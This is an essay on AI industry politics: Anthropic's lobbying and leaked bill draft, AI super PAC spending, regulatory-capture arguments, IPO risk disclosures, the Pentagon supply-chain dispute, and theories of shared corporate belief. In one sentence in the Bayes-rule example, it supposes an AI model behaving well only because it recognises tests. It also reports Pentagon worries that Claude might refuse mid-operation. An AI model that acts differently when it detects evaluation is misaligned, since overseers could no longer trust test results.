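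The court requirement would also have protected Anthropic. In June the government had forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks without first going to a judge. Mowshowitz thinks regulators need to be able to stop a model immediately and argue about it later, although he says the June order was a terrible way to do it. Anthropic had reason to fear abuse, because the administration had blacklisted it earlier in the year for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic might therefore sincerely want judges involved, and having them involved would also save it money.

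Anthropic's position on state laws is easier to check, because the company had put it in writing before the leak.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position on state AI laws |
|---|---|
| February | Opposed overriding them unless Congress passed stronger safeguards |
| June | States should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law" |
| October (leaked draft) | Override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
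| 30 November | Federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed |

Cimino said that Anthropic had always accepted a narrow override in exchange for a very strong national standard. The draft was consistent with that position if its standard was very strong, but most of the critics thought it was not. The override could also have affected two laws on independent assessment of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, which California had adopted only in September. Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite that part to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators. Amodei's November outline went further in the critics' direction. Public criticism therefore moved the company away from the weaker version it had offered in private.

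Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It had also spent at least $90,000 in California over the past year to promote data centre construction, which has far more to do with its need for computing power than with safety.

### Rival money in the 2026 elections

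Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the midterm elections. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws, and Public First wants stronger safeguards.

Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to filings reported in Stan's (2026) *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave Leading the Future $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of the rival network. The table also draws on NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

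| Network | Main sources of money | Spending | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still undecided in early reports |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei and other supporters of AI safety | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates for Congress won |
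| Meta's committees | Meta, which put in $65 million and then withdrew $25 million | Up to $40 million left to spend | Mostly state races |

Counts based on federal filings are lower. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* gives CNBC's totals up to 20 October, with about $34 million spent by Leading the Future's network and $39 million by groups that want stronger safeguards. These totals cover only independent spending on candidates for Congress.

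Anthropic says nobody may use its $40 million to influence an election. But paying for a group's policy advertising frees the group's other money for candidates, which weakens the condition. CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* notes that Public First Action supports two committees that give to candidates. Anthropic had supplied only $20 million of the $80 million the group had raised by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Personal gifts did not carry Anthropic's condition. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that Amodei gave $1 million to the network's super PAC and that Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter.

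The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation.

OpenAI had welcomed the RAISE Act, but its president, Brockman, helped pay for the defeat of Bores, who helped write the law. Brockman's donation was personal, so it does not prove that OpenAI as a company wanted Bores to lose. Anger among many OpenAI employees led Brockman to drop a planned second gift of $25 million. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

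The election results partly support him. Leading the Future won 85% of its races partly by choosing safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections by late October. Committees linked to Leading the Future took a risk in South Carolina, spending $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted 12 competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. AI and cryptocurrency committees had supported the losing side in nine of them.

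Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, but he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. The group's spokesman pointed out, however, that a law needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group that wants to block a bill needs far fewer senators than one that wants to pass it.

### Are the warnings a plan for regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to write or apply rules for the industry's benefit. Critics say that Anthropic and others exaggerate the danger of AI to obtain rules that only rich companies can afford. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) repeats this charge from *The Wall Street Journal*, together with Amodei's answer that his concern is authentic. If the charge is right, three things should follow:

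1. The leaders began to warn about AI after they had companies to protect.
2. Experts with nothing to gain are less worried.
3. The rules they propose cost smaller rivals more than their own companies.

The first prediction fails. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to the record of a long discussion about the risks of superintelligence that Amodei had with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said publicly that he hoped rival developers could be made to cooperate on safety. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded.

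The second is not much stronger. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate these figures. But Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticise it. Neither had a company to protect, whereas Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who dismisses these fears, runs one.

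The evidence on cost is mixed. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That would spare start-ups, but if compliance cost every covered company $20 million a year, the rule would favour the largest companies over their nearest challengers. A company with just over $500 million in revenue would pay about 4% of it, while one with $50 billion would pay 0.04%.

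Anthropic's leaked draft does not fit well with the theory that the company wants regulation to keep rivals out. A company with that aim would ask for expensive licences and strict tests, but the draft had high thresholds and let evaluators certify themselves, which would be cheap for everyone. It fits better with a simpler self-interest in light, uniform regulation, which critics usually accuse OpenAI and Meta of wanting.

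Andreessen made a subtler version of the charge in June 2023, using an old idea from economics. When American states banned the sale of alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competition. Evidence that Amodei worried about AI in 2013 shows that he is sincere, like the Baptists, but a sincere person can also profit. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China because he fears an authoritarian state with powerful AI, and the same policy holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Someone who believes the world is safer with his company in the lead will rarely notice a conflict between safety and the company's interests, and he can end up supporting policies that suit him without lying.

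This argument is hard to refute, but it applies to both sides. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) observes that accelerationists rarely admit how closely their principles match their financial interests. AI investors who sincerely believe that delay causes deaths also earn more if nobody delays.

A company's motives are easier to judge when its stated beliefs conflict with its interests. Licensed evaluators, stricter state laws and a regulator's power to stop models without waiting for a court would all cost Anthropic money or reduce its control. Its October draft left out all three, but Amodei's proposal of 30 November, as InfoCom describes it, included the first two. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January and will probably press for a law on frontier models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026),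 though Trump can veto it. Anthropic's lobbyists will then have to say whether a regulator should be able to stop a model before a judge has agreed.

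## Why do AI companies avoid naming an ideology?

AI companies publish their values at length, but most avoid naming an ideology. No frontier developer calls itself effective altruist or accelerationist, although several have leaders or investors with close ties to one of these movements. A company that adopted a label could lose recruits, investors, customers and government contracts, and would find it harder to change course. Some critics argue that the companies simply believe in nothing except growth.

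### How a vague mission holds people together

In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that leaders often gain from strategic ambiguity, the deliberate use of statements open to more than one reading, and that organisations don't always work best when everyone speaks as clearly as possible. People can agree on an abstract goal and fill in the details for themselves, which he called "unified diversity". Ambiguity also makes change easier, because a new policy can fit the old words, and it lets leaders deny having meant something that has become embarrassing.

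OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity works this way, and in the early years the company's name did too. In January 2016, weeks after the launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said "Open" meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was fine to keep the science private later. For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during its legal dispute with Musk.

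Vague commitments make a company harder to hold accountable, because its leaders can decide afterwards what a phrase like "broad benefit" required. Anyone can tell when a company breaks a specific promise, such as publishing every model's weights. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2016 to do open science would have understood the name differently from the people who chose it. When the company later stopped publishing most of its research, that employee would have struggled to show that it had broken a promise.

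### Employees who disagree

Few people know how to train frontier models, and they disagree about AI's dangers. A company that said AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, or called that fear foolish, would give some of them a reason to work elsewhere.

In a 2021 *Management Science* paper, *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance*, Vanessa Burbano of Columbia Business School tested how workers react to an employer's politics. She hired people for short paid jobs through an online labour marketplace. She told some of them, chosen at random, the employer's position on which bathrooms transgender people may use, and told others nothing. Workers who disagreed with the employer were less motivated than those who had heard no stance, and workers who agreed showed no statistically significant gain in motivation.

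Because of this asymmetry, a stance can hurt a company even when most of its staff share it. If 80% of employees agree and work no harder, while the other 20% disagree and do 10% less work, the company gets 2% less work overall.

The result may not carry over fully to AI companies. Burbano's workers did a brief task for an employer they would never meet, and the political issue had nothing to do with the task. At a frontier developer, the danger of AI is part of the job, and people can choose an employer because of its views. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, the campaigner Mikhail Samin complains that Anthropic says the words that attract effective altruists and rationalists, and that dozens of people who would refuse to make models more capable at OpenAI or Google DeepMind do that work at Anthropic. He doubts that the company as an institution cares. Anthropic's founders themselves present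 their devotion to the mission as a competitive advantage in hiring, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek guide to the company's prospectus.

Staying silent on politics can also drive employees away. In June 2020, some employees of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase walked out when Brian Armstrong, who runs the company, would not publicly endorse Black Lives Matter. That September, he announced that Coinbase would not take up or debate political causes unrelated to its mission. He offered at least four months' pay to anyone who wanted to leave, and about 60 people, or 5% of the staff, had accepted by early October.

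Coinbase still campaigned on cryptocurrency law, and in 2024 it was among the largest corporate donors in American elections. An AI company that copied the policy would have to make the same exception for its own industry. That exception would cover most of what its employees argue about, including weapons, surveillance, jobs and the pace of research.

### What Anthropic told investors about extinction

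A company selling shares to the public has to word its prospectus carefully, because American investors who sue over a misleading one need not prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that gave investors a 15% chance of catastrophe would therefore have to be ready to explain where the number came from.

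A company also takes a risk by saying too little. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of his former colleagues put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* The website The State of AI pointed out that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had stated his fears publicly under his own name. If the company played down the danger in its filing, his public statements would contradict it.

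Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, weaponize it or give it a high degree of autonomy.

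Anthropic describes human extinction as a concern that exists even "within our organization", without asserting it as the company's own belief (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). In another passage, it attributes the warning to researchers and policymakers (Newsbeast, *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*). It also says the risk arises if AI is "not developed and deployed responsibly" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Amodei has made a much stronger statement, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

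Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice". He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. His complaint about tone is fair, but Anthropic spends 93 pages on risk, so it is hardly hiding it. There is also an innocent reason for the wording, since Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees surely do not share one estimate of the existential risk. But Mowshowitz also reports that a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely, so their beliefs matter more to shareholders than the average employee's.

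Investors have more reason to ask how much profit Anthropic would give up for safety than to consider a warning of extinction. Such a warning is of little use in pricing a share, because no investor would be alive to bear the loss. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* found that an earlier draft called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure. Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July.

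Anthropic mentions its "Company Purpose" of developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit 42 times in its prospectus, by the Los Angeles Times' count, and says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve it. It also predicts that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. If that is true, safety and profit rarely conflict, and an investor can buy the shares without sharing the founders' fears.

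### Customers, changes of course and divided leaders

A bank or a school that buys an AI model wants it to answer questions, and may distrust a model whose maker is known for promoting a cause. Developers of frontier models also depend on a few large buyers. Five customers supplied 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Newmoney. That revenue exceeded $33 billion, so the five paid about $1.65 billion each on average, and losing one over politics would be expensive.

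The American government is a customer, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". That November, Anthropic published a test in which it asked models for the same help on opposing political sides, such as essays for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, close to Google's and xAI's models and ahead of GPT-5 at 89%. Anthropic designed the test and used Claude as the main grader, so the ranking is weak evidence. Publishing it shows how much Anthropic wanted buyers to see Claude as neutral between parties, even though the company openly trains Claude to have values.

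Precise commitments also make changing direction more embarrassing. Google had listed the weapons work it would not do, so journalists could report exactly what it dropped in 2025. When Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause training, Vox could describe this as downgrading a binding practice to an aspiration. Flexibility can also favour safety. Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would host outside evaluators on its own but slow down only with the rest of the industry. About five weeks later, the company delayed its next model on its own.

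Naming an ideology would also force leaders to settle disagreements that they can otherwise leave unresolved. In mid-2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised personal superintelligence and spent heavily to hire people who could build it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was telling audiences that large language models, the technology AI companies were competing to develop, would not reach human-level intelligence. Both men could work at Meta because its stated aims did not commit it to either view. This lasted until the company had to choose what to fund, and LeCun left a few months later to pursue his own approach.

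### Anthropic and the effective altruist label

Anthropic's leaders have kept their distance from effective altruism (EA) despite a long shared history. Vox reports that in the mid-2010s Dario and Daniela Amodei lived in an EA group house with Holden Karnofsky, one of the movement's founders. Daniela and Karnofsky married in 2017, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds existential risk research, led the company's first large funding round. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's most famous donor, invested about $500 million in 2022. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community and many from EA.

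In 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and had the impression that it was outdated. She had good reason to avoid it. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, a jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and the scandal damaged the movement's reputation. Her answer may also be accurate. A person can accept the movement's argument about AI without its views on charity, and thousands of Anthropic's employees joined long after the founders shared a group house. But her answer does not show how far the movement's ideas still guide Anthropic's leaders, and their history with the movement is better evidence of that.

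Opponents use the label anyway. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced his break with Anthropic in February 2026, he accused the company of cloaking itself in the rhetoric of effective altruism. Shultz (2026) made a similar charge in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, published the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He wrote that the company's newly rich employees were committed effective altruists, "hiding in plain sight", or at least curious about the movement. On that description, an employee who denies being an effective altruist may be hiding it, so no evidence could count against the charge.

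The label draws attention away from the issue in dispute. Hegseth and Anthropic disagreed over two uses of a product, which people can judge on their merits. By tying the company's position to an unpopular movement, Hegseth could present it as the demand of a sect. Anthropic would also gain little from accepting the label, because part of the safety movement has disowned the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

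### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, the American military used Claude in classified systems, and reportedly in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon then demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision.

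Amodei refused to give up the exceptions. In February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation bars the Pentagon from buying Claude and its contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), governments normally reserve this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and the Pentagon went on using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks failed.

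OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once. Altman said the agreement respected the same two principles, but it relied heavily on existing law to define them. Vox pointed out that the agreement seemed to allow the government to analyse data collected in bulk on Americans without a warrant, and after an outcry OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance. Both companies claimed similar values, but Anthropic lost the work because it had stated its limits in terms that the Pentagon could not reinterpret.

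Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation violated the company's freedom of speech, because the government wanted "to make a public example" of it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other 2–1. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two courts disagreed less than the results suggest. The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without malice, but held that the second law does not require malice. It was enough that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that one potential operation would break its terms of use.

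Commanders need to know that their tools will work, and one can argue on democratic grounds that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how a country fights. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to forbid its contractors from using Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery.

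Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their brief, in which they note that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he issued the formal findings behind it. They argue that no developer can keep a promise about safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" brings the same punishment. A company that accepts their reasoning would do best to publish no specific limits.

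The designation was still in force in late November. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant one because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that the company banned battlefield management and weapons development, a broader list than the two exceptions at the centre of the dispute.

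Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It also told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Stating a value precisely had become a business risk that securities law required Anthropic to disclose.

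### Do the companies have an ideology to hide?

These reasons apply only if a company has beliefs it would rather not name. A company may instead believe in nothing beyond growth, and choose whatever words help it hire and sell. Both kinds of company would publish a vague mission, so they look alike from outside. They should differ in what their leaders write privately and in what they do when growth and belief conflict.

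| Evidence | Expected if a company conceals an ideology | Expected if it wants only growth |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Leaders argue from beliefs that they don't state in public | Leaders argue from revenue, and treat values as publicity |
| Private lobbying | More radical than the public position | Closer to the company's commercial interest |
| A profitable request that breaks a stated value | The company refuses, even when it could comply quietly | The company complies, or refuses only when the publicity is worth more |
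| A change in what pays | Policy stays the same | Policy follows the money |

Private documents give mixed evidence that the companies conceal their beliefs. Sutskever's 2016 email fits concealment, since the founders held a view of openness that they did not tell recruits. In a private journal from 2017, which came out in Musk's lawsuit, Greg Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion, but a person can want to be rich and also believe in a mission. In a July 2025 message to staff that *Wired* obtained, Amodei defended seeking money from Gulf states, writing that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He still wanted the money, but the moral compromise clearly troubled him, so growth was not his only interest.

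Anthropic's lobbying does not suggest a hidden ideology. The bill it showed to Congress in private was weaker than its public position, the opposite of what one would expect if it were hiding one. Its refusal to drop the Pentagon exceptions is hard to explain by a desire for growth alone, because the company risked its government business and much of its trade with contractors. The refusal brought some benefit, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart within days. But Amodei could not have counted on that, and extra downloads do little to make up for billions of dollars in lost contracts.

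In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says that Altman, Amodei and many of their employees hold a "technological salvation ideology", in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. His theory is difficult to test while investors are generous, because someone who wants to bring about superintelligence and someone who wants to get rich will both build larger models. They would act differently if larger models stopped being profitable, because the believer would keep building them, or if a profitable model looked too dangerous to finish.

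The explanations that a company is hiding its beliefs or has none don't fit Anthropic well. Amodei has published tens of thousands of words about what he believes, so the company is avoiding a label more than hiding its views. The pursuit of growth explains more about Microsoft, which announced a humanist alternative to the race for AGI while owning more than a quarter of OpenAI. The best evidence on any of these companies would be records of leaders privately giving each other their reasons for disputed decisions, before those decisions became public.

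## What would it take for a whole company to share one ideology?

For a whole company to share an ideology, its people would have to agree on what they want, how dangerous AI is, how soon it will become powerful, and what the company should do about it. Selective hiring, years of shared work and the departure of people who disagree all make such agreement more likely. Fast growth makes it less likely, and frontier developers have grown very fast.

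### Agreement on ends, facts and actions

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at hacking. The developer can release it now, with safeguards, or wait six months, during which a rival will probably release a similar model with weaker safeguards. Four employees advise the chief executive. The numbers are invented.

| Employee | Main aim | Chance of a major attack if the company releases now | Chance if it waits | Advice |
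|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Prevent attacks | 2% | 6% | Release |
| Ben | Prevent attacks | 10% | 6% | Wait |
| Chloe | Prevent attacks | 2% | 6% | Wait |
| Dan | Increase revenue | 2% | 6% | Release |

Ana and Ben want the same thing but disagree about a fact. If new tests showed that the safeguards were easy to break, Ana might raise her estimate to 10% and join Ben. Chloe accepts Ana's aim and numbers, but thinks a company must not supply the tool for an attack, even to prevent a worse one by somebody else. No test could settle her disagreement with Ana, which is about what a company may do for a good end.

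Dan gives the same advice as Ana, but if her estimate rose above 6%, she would change her advice and he would not, because he would still want the revenue. Agreement on one decision is therefore weak evidence of organisational coherence, which is the degree to which people across a company share goals and beliefs and would decide a disputed case the same way without being told how. An outsider would need to see several decisions, made on different facts, to tell whether people at a company reason like Ana or like Dan.

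Besley and Persson say that economists have often treated an organisation's culture as a set of beliefs and ignored the underlying values. They model culture as values that people have internalised. An ideology needs both beliefs and values. Colleagues can usually agree on beliefs more easily, because they can look at the same evidence.

AI researchers who share a fear can still disagree about much else. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But they disagreed about when it would happen and whether governments should set "red lines", meaning limits that would trigger a strong response if a developer crossed them. Almost all favoured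 more transparency.

They also disagreed about what companies would do. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six gave answers in between. Someone who expects secrecy will worry most about what happens inside companies, while someone who expects release will worry more about misuse by customers.

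Only seven of the 25 interviewees worked at a frontier developer at the time, so the interviews cannot show how divided any one company is. The researchers had invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have had stronger views than those who did not. University researchers doubted explosive progress more than company researchers did. This may be because people inside the companies know more, or because people who expect explosive progress are more likely to take jobs there.

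### Who joins and who leaves

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider theorised that people with similar outlooks end up in the same organisations. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises his cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations whose members resemble them, those members choose recruits like themselves, and people who do not fit leave. Over time the organisation becomes more uniform, even if nobody plans it.

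An AI company has many chances to filter out people who don't share its ideology. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone will rarely apply for a job building it. An interviewer may mark down a candidate who finds the company's fears silly, and call it a lack of "culture fit". An employee who keeps losing the same argument eventually looks for another job. Founders have a lasting influence because they choose the first employees, who then choose the next.

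The evidence for the attraction stage is thin. In the experiment behind *Do People Make the Place?*, participants chose between job offers from two organisations. If Schneider was right, the two organisations should have attracted people with different psychological needs. Of the needs measured, the groups differed only in their need for achievement. Beliefs about AI concern the purpose of the job, so they might sort people more strongly than those needs did.

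Attrition makes a company more uniform, but not necessarily more like its founders. For example, a company might have 1,000 employees, 40% of whom are committed to its original ideology. If 20% of the committed employees leave in frustration each year, compared with 10% of the others, and only a fifth of their replacements are committed, the committed share drops to about 35% after one year. Employees then agree with one another slightly more than before, although nobody has changed their mind.

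### Socialisation, rewards and rules

A company can also change people after it hires them. Jennifer Chatman (1991), in *Matching People and Organizations*, followed 171 new auditors at eight large American accounting firms. The auditors socialised most vigorously, through activities such as spending time with mentors and attending company events, fitted their firm's values better than the others. Recruits whose values already matched the firm's settled in faster and stayed longer. It may be easier for an auditor to absorb a firm's attitude to teamwork than for an AI engineer to accept that the company's product might end humanity.

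Much of a company's ideology spreads between colleagues without instructions from management. In Brookings' *Researchers United?* (2025), a venture capitalist who invests in AI suggests that employees who care about the risks can pass on their beliefs to new hires, who may be more enamoured with the company and slower to criticise it. He also urges them not to hire only "true believers", a temptation he sees at some AI laboratories.

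Pay and promotion can get employees to act alike without sharing the same goals. If a company promotes engineers who delay a launch to fix a safety problem, an engineer who doesn't share its goals will delay launches too, as long as promotion depends on it. But an employee whose savings are mostly in company stock has a financial incentive to believe that the next release is safe, whatever he thought when he joined.

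Written rules work in a similar way. If a safety framework forbids releasing any model that fails a certain test, Ana and Ben only have to agree on whether the model failed, even if they disagree on the odds of an attack. Rules can replace some shared belief, but people still have to use their own judgement in unexpected cases.

Publishing values is not enough to spread them. *Strong Corporate Culture Leads to Strong Performance*, a summary on the University of Chicago's business school website, reports that a company's proclaimed values appear irrelevant to its performance. Companies performed better when employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical, although success may also make employees think better of their managers. Publicly traded companies were less able to sustain integrity as a value.

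A company may also look more united than it is. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, analyse why people enforce norms that go against their own beliefs, which can lead an organisation's norms to differ from what its members think. They expect such norms to be more likely in attractive organisations. At a company where jobs are prestigious and extremely well paid, an employee who wants to stay has a reason to show disapproval of a colleague's doubts while privately sharing them. Anonymous surveys would reveal more about what employees at such a company believe than its meetings do.

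### Why colleagues' beliefs converge

In *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010), the economist Eric Van den Steen explained how colleagues can come to think alike even if none of them values agreement for its own sake. In his model, people begin with different beliefs about which course of action will work. They want colleagues who will choose correctly, so they prefer those who share their own beliefs.

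Suppose a researcher is choosing between two AI companies, and her shares in either would be worth $1 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She thinks the company that tests slowly has a 70% chance of success and the one that releases quickly has a 40% chance. To her, the shares are worth $700,000 at the slow company and $400,000 at the fast one, so the fast one would have to pay her $300,000 more. A researcher with the opposite beliefs would want the same premium to join the slow company. So even if both researchers care only about money, they end up working with people who agree with them.

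Shared experience then brings colleagues closer. Two of them disagree about a new method for controlling AI, and one gives it an 80% chance of working while the other gives it 20%. They run five tests, each of which the method is twice as likely to pass if it works as if it does not. It passes all five. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, each pass doubles the odds that the method works:

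- The optimist's odds rise from 4 to 1 to 128 to 1, or about 99%.
- The sceptic's odds rise from 1 to 4 to 8 to 1, or about 89%.

The gap between the two people has shrunk from 60 percentage points to about 10. But if the AI model behaved well only because it could tell a test from real use, passing the tests proved nothing, and both people are now confident and wrong. Colleagues also learn only about the methods their company tries. If a company releases its models gradually and no disaster follows, its staff become more confident in gradual release but gain no experience of the alternatives.

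Van den Steen expects shared beliefs to be strongest in older and more successful firms, and in those where employees make important decisions. Frontier developers have been very successful and let researchers decide a great deal. But most are young, and most of their employees arrived too recently to have learned much together.

### What a shared mission does to pay

Employees who believe in a mission will do some of their work for its own sake. Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) works out how this changes what an organisation should pay them. They had schools, hospitals and other providers of collective goods in mind, but the logic also applies to a company with a mission.

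In their model, the worker's effort *e* is the probability that a project succeeds. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2. The worker receives a bonus *b* for success and also values success personally by an amount *m*, which is zero for someone who cares only about money. The worker therefore chooses *e* = *b* + *m*. If success is worth *V* to the organisation, it keeps *V* − *b* from each success, so its expected gain is (*V* − *b*)(*b* + *m*). The bonus that maximises this gain is (*V* − *m*)/2, or zero if the worker values success at least as much as the organisation does.

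A good outside offer changes the answer, because the organisation then has to match it. The table uses *V* = 0.6, leaves out the fixed wage, and assumes that the outside offer is worth 0.125 to the worker.

| Worker | Bonus, poor outside offers | Effort, poor outside offers | Bonus, good outside offer | Effort, good outside offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about money (*m* = 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
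| Shares the mission (*m* = 0.3) | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A worker who shares an organisation's mission costs less to employ than one who doesn't. She also works harder if her other job options are poor, but not if they are good, because the market then determines how much effort the organisation has to buy. Leading AI researchers have good options. Brookings mentions pay packages of $5 million or more a year for the best. A developer with a convincing mission should therefore expect mainly to save on pay, which gives a developer with no real mission a reason to pretend to have one.

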